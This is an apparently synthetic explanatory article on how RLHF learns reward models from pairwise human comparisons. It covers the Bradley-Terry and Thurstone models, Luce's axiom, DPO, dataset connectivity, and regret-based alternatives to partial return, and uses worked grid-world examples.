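# Modelling human evaluation in reinforcement learning: pairwise preference models and their assumptions

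## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People look at two examples of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program fits a numerical score to many such choices, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour with a high score. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models.

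A reward model is a learned function that scores a piece of behaviour, such as one step of a robot or one answer from a chatbot. The only data for learning it are the choices of an evaluator, the person who compares behaviours. Developers connect these choices to scores with a preference model, a formula that gives the probability that the evaluator prefers one behaviour to another. This formula is an assumption about how people choose, and developers usually fix it before they collect any comparisons.

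### States, actions and returns

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a three-by-three grid, from a depot in the bottom-left corner to a door in the bottom-right corner. A flower bed fills the square between them. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that follows each action. For example, it could be −1 for every move, with a further −5 for entering the flower bed and +10 for reaching the door.

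A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, here from depot to door, and the return is the sum of rewards over it. The route through the flower bed takes two moves, with rewards of −6 and +9, so its return is 3. The way round takes four moves, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +9, so its return is 6. The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from there onwards under a given policy. Under the policy of going round, the depot has a value of 6 and the last square before the door has a value of 9. The standard formulation, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the return falls to 2.1 for the flower bed route and about 3.9 for the way round, which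 is still the higher of the two.

A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards in it. Over the first two moves, the robot in the flower bed has a partial return of 3, and the robot going round has a partial return of −2.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards. This is easy in a grid world but much harder for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses as motivating examples. The reward for such a task would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Demonstrations are an alternative, but a person cannot easily demonstrate how a machine with many joints and no human shape should move. Judging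 behaviour is easier because people only have to recognise good behaviour when they see it.

### Why evaluators compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked evaluators for comparisons instead of scores, mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found the same with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The belief is now common, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives it as the reason comparisons are popular, while describing it as an assumption.

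There is decent evidence that people make fewer errors when they compare items than when they score them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 subjects in each. Each subject received, at random, either a scoring or a comparing version of the same questions, which covered such things as the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. The researchers then converted the scores into the comparisons they implied. People who compared directly were faster and made fewer errors in all seven tasks. The gap in error rates was largest for distances (17% against 46%) and smallest for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where no right answer exists and "error" meant disagreement between subjects. Scores can be sorted, so they should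 contain all the information that comparisons do. Because direct comparisons were nevertheless more accurate, Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare by first scoring each item in their heads. But a comparison yields only one bit of information, so comparing is better overall only where its errors are rare enough to make up for that.

For judgements of quality, which are closer to what RLHF needs, the results conflict. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. In machine translation, however, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit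 Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found almost equal agreement between raters, 0.23 for five-point marks and 0.24 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect. Correcting for each rater's tendency to mark high or low raised agreement on the marks to 0.28, and reward models fitted to the corrected marks tracked translation quality better than those fitted to comparisons. The format can also change the judgements themselves, as in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), where annotators rated responses from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs, and the two sets of ratings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons.

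Comparisons also discard how strongly a labeller prefers one response to another. Correcting a dangerous medical error on one prompt counts as one win, and so does improving the wording on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm limited to such data can always pick the model a developer would most prefer, because the data do not determine how to trade off improvements on different prompts. They asked five labellers how much they would pay for each improvement, over more than 25,000 pairs of responses, which took roughly 6–10% longer per item than plain choices. A model fitted to these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to plain choices. The test favours the model trained on amounts, but it suggests that people can report how strong their preferences are.

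None of this has changed practice much. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

### The training loop of 2017

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human preferences in small problems, often with features that they designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, and their loop is the template for most of what followed. Its parts run side by side:

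1. The policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from these trajectories and shows them to an evaluator as clips of one to two seconds. The evaluator picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
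3. The reward model learns to predict the answers collected so far, and the updated model goes back to step 1.

Fitting a reward model to evaluators' choices requires a preference model, which gives the probability of each choice. Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards within each clip and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the difference between the two sums into a probability. They also assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They fitted several reward models and averaged their predictions, and they sent evaluators the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and it made results worse on some tasks.

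The researchers chose short clips to use human time efficiently. Earlier experiments had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Using clips required about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. Evaluators learned less from each frame as clips grew longer, but very short clips left them unsure what was happening. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out the scene.

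| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most; never past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by the Hopper robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
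| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | Level for much of the episode; confused by changes of background |

Evaluators took three to five seconds on average to answer, so the experiments on existing tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. They saw less than 1% of what the system did. In two cases, their feedback worked better than the built-in reward. In Enduro, one of the two, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, which the game's score does not reward. The evidence is limited because each result with human feedback on the existing tasks comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves supplied the judgements for the last three rows of the table.

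Collecting new comparisons throughout training matters because the policy changes. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on the behaviour of an untrained policy, and it guided later policies poorly. In Pong, one such system learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

### From robots to language models

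A language model fits the same scheme in a simpler form. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an environment that presents a prompt, takes a response, gives one reward and ends the episode. Because there is only one step, the return equals the reward, and there is no need to divide credit among steps.

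About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT. To provide data for the reward model, they ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Unlike the robots, a language model starts from a policy worth keeping, since it can already write. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from it. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, training maximises the average of

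R(x, y) = r(x, y) − τ log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy at the start. The weight τ, which many papers write as β, sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the policy has become eight times as likely to give some response as it was at the start, then with τ = 0.1 that response loses about 0.2 points of reward.

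Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the responses varied, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and it kept the text coherent and on topic in their style experiments, where evaluators judged only the style of a passage. The penalty could not correct flaws in the evaluators' judgements. After 60,000 human labels, the group's summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some evaluators treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

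Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The exact solution to the penalised objective is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = τ log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + τ log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and takes too much computation to evaluate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The probability of each human choice can then be written in terms of the policy alone, and developers can train the policy directly to make the recorded choices likely, without reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the same preference model, including any false assumptions in it, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their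 survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They add that DPO guarantees the KL constraint only at the final solution, not during training, and they think this is why it overfits more easily.

### The choices inside a preference model

Whichever route developers take, they have to settle five matters, often by default.

1. What does the evaluator judge? Christiano and colleagues assumed the partial return. On the grid, that predicts a preference for the robot in the flower bed (3) over the robot that has set off round it (−2), although the way round has the higher return. Someone who judges the quality of the robot's decisions would choose the other clip.

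2. Choices vary, even when the same person sees the same pair twice. The formula has to state how quickly mistakes become rarer as the gap between two options widens, and whether some mistakes remain however wide it gets.

3. One score may not be enough. Lambert points out that a single number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all at once. It also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

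4. Somebody's judgements go into the pool and other people's do not. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues say plainly that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

5. Finally, training has to maximise something, and the usual target is the average reward, less the KL penalty. A policy that scores 6 every time has the same average as one that scores 7 in 99 cases out of 100 and −93 in the last.

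## The Bradley-Terry model: from choices to scores

The 2017 robot experiments, InstructGPT and DPO all use the Bradley-Terry preference model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it.

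The model gives each option a positive strength w. The probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A ≻ B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, evaluators choose A three times out of four. Machine learning researchers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, the score s = log w, which can be positive or negative. The same formula then becomes

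P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(A) − s(B)]) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In RLHF the reward model supplies the scores. The two clips of the delivery robot differ by 5 in partial return (3 against −2), so the model predicts that evaluators choose the robot in the flower bed 99.3% of the time.

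### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a rule about how people choose from a set. Suppose that 60% of customers in a café choose coffee, 30% tea and 10% milk. Luce's choice axiom holds that removing an option leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. When the milk runs out, coffee is still twice as popular as tea, so its share rises to two thirds. In symbols, if P_T(i) is the probability of choosing i from the full set T, the probability of choosing it from a smaller set S is

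P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), summing over every k in S

The Bradley-Terry model follows if we define each option's strength as its probability of being chosen from the full set and let S contain only A and B.

In the best-known objection to the axiom, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route. The axiom implies that cars and the red bus must still have equal shares. If nobody cares about colour, the two buses also have equal shares, so each option gets a third. In reality, the drivers would keep driving and the two buses would split the other half. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers often use the axiom anyway because it keeps the mathematics tractable.

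RLHF avoids part of this problem because evaluators usually choose between two options at a time. For pairs, the axiom reduces to the rule that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The statistician I. J. Good derived the model from this rule alone in 1955. The rule also makes the model useful by letting it predict choices between options that nobody has compared.

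### Noise added to each score

An older approach, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, models the evaluator's impression of each option. Each time someone looks at option i, their impression equals the option's score plus random noise, u(i) = s(i) + ε(i), and they pick the option with the stronger impression. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. The difference between two normal variables is also normal, so P(A ≻ B) = Φ(s(A) − s(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and scores are measured in standard deviations of that difference.

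The Bradley-Terry model comes from the same story with a different noise distribution, the Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^−x). Its bell curve leans to one side, with a longer tail of high values. Adding the score gives P(u(i) ≤ x) = exp(−w(i)e^−x). A wins whenever B's impression falls below A's, so the calculation takes each value x that A's impression could have and multiplies its probability density by the chance that B's is lower:

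P(A ≻ B) = ∫ exp(−w(B)e^−x) · w(A)e^−x exp(−w(A)e^−x) dx

= w(A)/[w(A) + w(B)] · ∫ [w(A) + w(B)] e^−x exp(−[w(A) + w(B)]e^−x) dx

The remaining integral is the total probability of a Gumbel variable with strength w(A) + w(B). It equals 1, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues recount a rationale for each distribution. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise is approximately normal. If it depends only on the strongest stimulus, its noise is Gumbel for most familiar kinds of stimuli. We cannot tell from pairwise choices which rationale is right, because these choices depend only on the difference between two noise terms. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that other distributions can produce the same differences as the Gumbel. The Gumbel is the only distribution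 that fits Luce's axiom only if people also choose among three options. Thurstone chose normal noise tentatively and suggested trying other distributions.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models usually give very similar fits and differ mainly in how fast upsets become rare as the gap between scores grows. If five options are ranked so that each beats the next 75% of the time, the last beats the first once in 82 comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model and about once in 290 in Thurstone's.

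The noise can also come from differences between evaluators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each evaluator has a fixed opinion, made up of a shared score and a personal bias, and that the randomness comes from which evaluator answers. The formula is the same, so it can't be used to tell whether evaluators disagree with each other or one person's answers vary.

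### Fitting the scores

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices probable. The loss is the negative log-likelihood,

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response that the evaluator chose for prompt x and y⁻ is the one they rejected. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 75% costs 0.29, a coin flip costs 0.69, and a choice to which it gave 25% costs 1.39. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the other answer. When every option has its own score, these forces cancel at the best fit, where each option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

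Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, which depends only on differences between scores. Since developers compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives this as a reason developers struggle to set a threshold for an acceptable answer.

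In tasks with many steps, the missing constant can change which behaviour is best. Subtracting 2 from the reward for every move on the delivery robot's grid does not change comparisons between clips of equal length. But it lowers the return of the two-move route through the flower bed from 3 to −1, and that of the four-move way round from 6 to −2, so the robot should now drive through the flowers. Multiplying all scores by a constant does change the predicted choices, because the scale of the scores reflects how reliably evaluators pick the better option. Many papers write this reliability as a separate rationality parameter, β.

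### When no scores fit

Suppose that evaluators prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Each preference has odds of 3 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that evaluators prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 91%.

Suppose that evaluators prefer A to C only 60% of the time. The 75% figures require a gap of 2.2 between the scores of A and C, and the 60% figure requires a gap of 0.4. No scores satisfy both, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs the evaluators saw.

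| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Fit with a tenth as many | 72% | 72% | 87% |
| Fit with equally many | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Fit with ten times as many | 56% | 56% | 62% |

Assuming a different noise distribution would not help. Fang and colleagues point out that all the standard models based on score differences share a property called strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Preferences violate this if A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time but A beats C only 60% of the time. They also violate it if they form a cycle, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A. The restriction is severe because the model has so few scores to work with. Ten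 options form 45 pairs, and the model has to produce all 45 probabilities from nine independent score differences.

How often each pair is compared can also affect which option gets the highest score. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. If all pairs are compared equally often, B gets the highest score even though A usually beats both B and C, because B's near-certain wins over C outweigh its narrow losses to A. If evaluators compare A with B five times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A gets the highest score.

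Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what happens in general. They start from the data, described as the probability P(x, y, y′) of drawing a record in which response y beat response y′ on prompt x. Scores that reproduce the preferences exist exactly when there is a positive function h for which

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

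for every pair in the data. The function h plays the part of the strength w. In the example of 75%, 75% and 60%, h(A)/h(B) and h(B)/h(C) would both have to be 3 while h(A)/h(C) was 1.5.

This condition is hard to check directly, but Pukdee and colleagues link it to how developers produce the data. It holds whenever the winner and the loser are drawn independently, given the prompt, from two distributions, p₊ for winners and p₋ for losers. The score is then log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)], so a response that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores log 3, or about 1.1. Pairing a good model's output with a separate output from a bad model meets the condition, but creating each winner by editing the loser probably doesn't. The data can also satisfy the ratio condition without independent draws, provided that some independent process would give the same preference probabilities.

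When the condition fails, training still converges on something definite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average over compared pairs of D_KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference)

where D_KL is the KL divergence between the two probabilities for a pair. The fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often the data contain it. This weighting produces the differences between the rows of the table.

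They confirmed the result in a simulation with two sets of preferences, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that they had distorted without changing the Bradley-Terry scores that fit it best. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the distorted set. More data of the same kind would not remove the rest of the error in the distorted set. Scores can be stable even when the model is false, so a developer who wants to test the model has to check its predicted probabilities against repeated choices.

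### Margin and connectivity

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, we have to estimate its scores from a limited number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number needed to rank responses correctly depends on two quantities.

The margin is the gap between the true scores of two responses. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the estimated order is correct. In a simulation with 16 items, replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ranks kept the order but widened the smallest margins. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but the benefit shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

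Connectivity measures how well the comparisons can reveal scoring errors that would affect the model's later use. It is based on the ratio between how much two candidate score functions differ on the pairs in the data and how much they differ on the responses on which the developer will use the model. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all choices of the two functions. If evaluators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, adding the same constant to both scores in one group does not change the loss, so connectivity is zero. A neural network can connect the groups if it has learned features that they share. The error in the estimated score gaps is at most proportional to one over the connectivity.

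In the simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only where margins were already large. Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

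| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat two datasets with larger margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's connectivity, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The result is modest support for the theory. UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test, and PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF despite being lower on both measures. The test's correct answers came from another reward model, not people.

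### Near-certain preferences

The rule that multiplies odds makes some predictions very sensitive to small changes in preference rates. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 99% of the time, and also prefer C to B 99% of the time. Both then have odds of 99 to 1 over B, so the model predicts that A beats C 50% of the time. But if A's rate against B is really 99.9%, less than one percentage point higher, its odds are 999 to 1, and the model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time.

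Developers would need a lot of data to notice such a change. An option that wins 99% of the time has a 37% chance of winning 100 comparisons in a row. If it wins every comparison, no finite score fits best, because a higher score always makes the record more probable.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) analyse this sensitivity in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. By their formula, a small change in the rate of A over B changes the predicted rate of A over C by about 25 times as much when both known preferences are 99%, and by the same amount when both are 50%. They prove that this multiplier has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. The proof covers any smooth, symmetric model based on score differences, including Thurstone's, though Thurstone's prediction in the example above moves only from 50% to 78%.

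Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained language models behave this way by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented questions about whether it preferred dogs, cats or birds. They fixed the preference within one pair at 99%, varied the preference within another from 0 to 100%, and left the third pair out of the data. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. But some of these swings occurred where the formula predicts little sensitivity, which they suspect was due to the model's existing biases and the difficulty of training. The experiment shows that learned preferences can be unstable, but it does not establish that the Bradley-Terry model is the cause.

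Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or soften the strongest preferences in their data. Fragility may be tolerable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, but they suggest softening the preferences for general-purpose models. They also show that the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the formula to rankings of three or more options, is less sensitive, although rankings cost more to collect.

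### Whether the right order is enough

A reward model with inaccurate probabilities may still rank responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, that developers need only a correct ranking. For example, someone who generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score would keep the same response under any scores that rank the responses in the same order.

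The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, the size of each gain in reward matters, so stretching some gaps between scores and shrinking others changes the result. The gaps also matter when an action has uncertain consequences. Suppose a bad, a fair and a good outcome score 0, 2 and 3. A guaranteed fair outcome then beats an even gamble between bad and good, which averages 1.5. If the good outcome scores 10 instead, the order is the same, but the gamble averages 5 and beats the fair outcome.

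If only the order of the scores matters, the Bradley-Terry model is one of several options. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison, without using the opposing response as input. The classifier's log-odds of a win serve as the score. Developers can use any standard classification algorithm, including decision trees. The method ignores that a good response may have lost to an even better one. But if winners and losers are drawn independently, as in the condition of Pukdee and colleagues, the log-odds converge to the Bradley-Terry score, log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)].

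Another reason reward models depart from the original method is that they have far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Each response typically appears in a single comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. By contrast, a public chatbot leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in more than 26,000 on average. A reward model has to estimate scores from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that the network can recover the true reward differences this way if the reward varies smoothly with those features.

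The two methods were tested against each other in more than 12,000 runs. These covered six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets of prompts (one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness), and between 5,000 and 40,000 pairwise comparisons. Existing reward models stood in for human evaluators, with errors added deliberately at rates from 5% to 38%. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the stand-in evaluator scored that response.

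The classifiers did better overall and at every quantity of data, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean about 16% wrong labels if all disagreement came from independent errors. The simulated evaluators erred at exactly the rates that the Bradley-Terry formula prescribes, so a false preference model cannot explain why Bradley-Terry did worse overall. The runs don't show how the methods compare when people's errors follow some other pattern, or when reinforcement learning replaces picking the best of 500.

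Sun and colleagues also had the simulated evaluators compare responses to different prompts, and this produced better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt. The gain was largest where the responses to a prompt were all of similar quality, as two random responses from the same model often are. Comparisons across prompts also determine how the constants for different prompts relate to each other, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do. But while a reward model can easily score an answer about cooking and an answer about tax law on one scale, people might find the two much harder to compare.

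## What the evaluator is assumed to judge in a segment

The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choices, but developers must still decide what a segment's score measures. Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, which ignores everything outside the segment. In chess, where the only reward comes with the result, this would imply that evaluators are indifferent between any two segments from the middle of a game, even if one shows a player blundering away the queen. In three other proposals, the score also depends on where the segment leads.

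### Four possible quantities

These proposals also use the optimal value V*(s), which is the return the robot can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the return it can expect from s if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The difference, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is the optimal advantage of the action. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.

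| Quantity | Formula for a segment |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) |
| Regret | Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], or −Σ A*(s, a) |
| Change in expected return | Σ r(s, a) + V*(end) − V*(start) |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(end), where V is the evaluator's own estimate |

The sums are over the steps of the segment. Each preference model applies the logistic function to the difference between two segments' scores, and higher regret makes a segment less likely to be preferred. All four models assume that the reward for a step does not depend on what happened earlier.

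Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as an alternative to partial return. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that evaluators split evenly. The optimal value at the start is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave the robot in a state worth −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away leave it in a state worth −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Because the regrets differ by 4, the regret model predicts that evaluators choose the first clip 98% of the time.

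The two models can also predict opposite choices. On the delivery robot's grid, the partial return model strongly favours the clip of the robot in the flower bed (3 against −2). But the robot going round has made no mistakes, while the one in the flower bed has given up 3 points of return (3 instead of 6). The regret model therefore predicts that 95% choose the robot going round.

The regret calculation for the two clips on the way to the goal subtracts the partial return and the end value from the start value, which gives the negative of the change in expected return. Regret always equals this negative when each action has only one possible outcome, but the two can differ when luck plays a part. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) therefore treat regret and change in expected return as separate models in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Suppose a lottery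 ticket costs 2 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 1,000, so that buying it loses 1 on average. Buying has a regret of 1 whether the ticket wins or loses, but the change in expected return is 998 for a winning ticket and −2 for a losing one. An evaluator who judges decisions would prefer to see a person keep their money than buy the winning ticket, and one who judges outcomes would prefer the opposite.

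Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed the bootstrapped return. Unlike regret, it leaves out the value of the start state and uses the evaluator's estimate of future return in place of the end state's true optimal value. Leaving out the start state matters when two clips begin in different places. Suppose one robot starts ten steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it, while another starts three steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction. If the evaluator's estimates are correct, the bootstrapped returns are −10 and −7, so the model predicts that evaluators will choose the second robot 95% of the time, because it is still closer to the goal. Models based on regret or change in expected return predict a preference for the first robot.

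These distinctions mostly disappear when evaluators compare whole trajectories. If both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and transitions are deterministic, all four models predict the same choices, provided the evaluator assigns no value to anything after the episode ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated evaluators that compare whole trajectories, because partial return seemed to the researchers a poor imitation of how people judge segments.

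### What unlimited choices would reveal

Knox and colleagues also compared how much the choices would reveal about the reward if evaluators followed each model exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices over all pairs of segments would be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

The regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret, the minimum, exactly when all its actions are optimal. Any reward function that reproduces the evaluator's choices must rank the segments in the same order by regret, so the same segments must have the lowest regret. Those segments contain every optimal action in every state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof requires only that evaluators choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal, so it does not rely on the logistic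 function.

Partial return is not identifiable in three situations. The first is when evaluators never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning some positive amount. An evaluator who judges partial return always ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the win is worth more than 10. If choices were noisy, how often people chose the win would indicate its size. Change in expected return has the same weakness, because it also ranks outcomes after chance has determined them.

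The problem can also arise without luck. Suppose a shortcut takes one step with a reward of −10, while a detour takes two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, but the shortcut is better if each has a reward of −6. Error-free comparisons of single steps give the same results in both cases, because each detour step has a higher reward than the shortcut step.

The second situation is when episodes can have different lengths, and noise does not help in this case. The unknown constant that could send the delivery robot through the flowers can even make a robot avoid its goal. In the example with the goal five steps away, add 2 to the reward for every step, so that each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Both clips now have a partial return of 2, and the partial return model still predicts an even split. But a robot that maximises the new reward should never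 reach the goal, because the episode would end and it would earn no more points. The same choices therefore fit both a reward that favours reaching the goal and one that favours avoiding it. Under the regret model they do not fit both, because stepping towards the goal is optimal under one reward and a mistake under the other.

Knox and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where partial return performed catastrophically in tasks of varying length until they added a stopgap. They suspect the problem partly explains why researchers often force every episode to have the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

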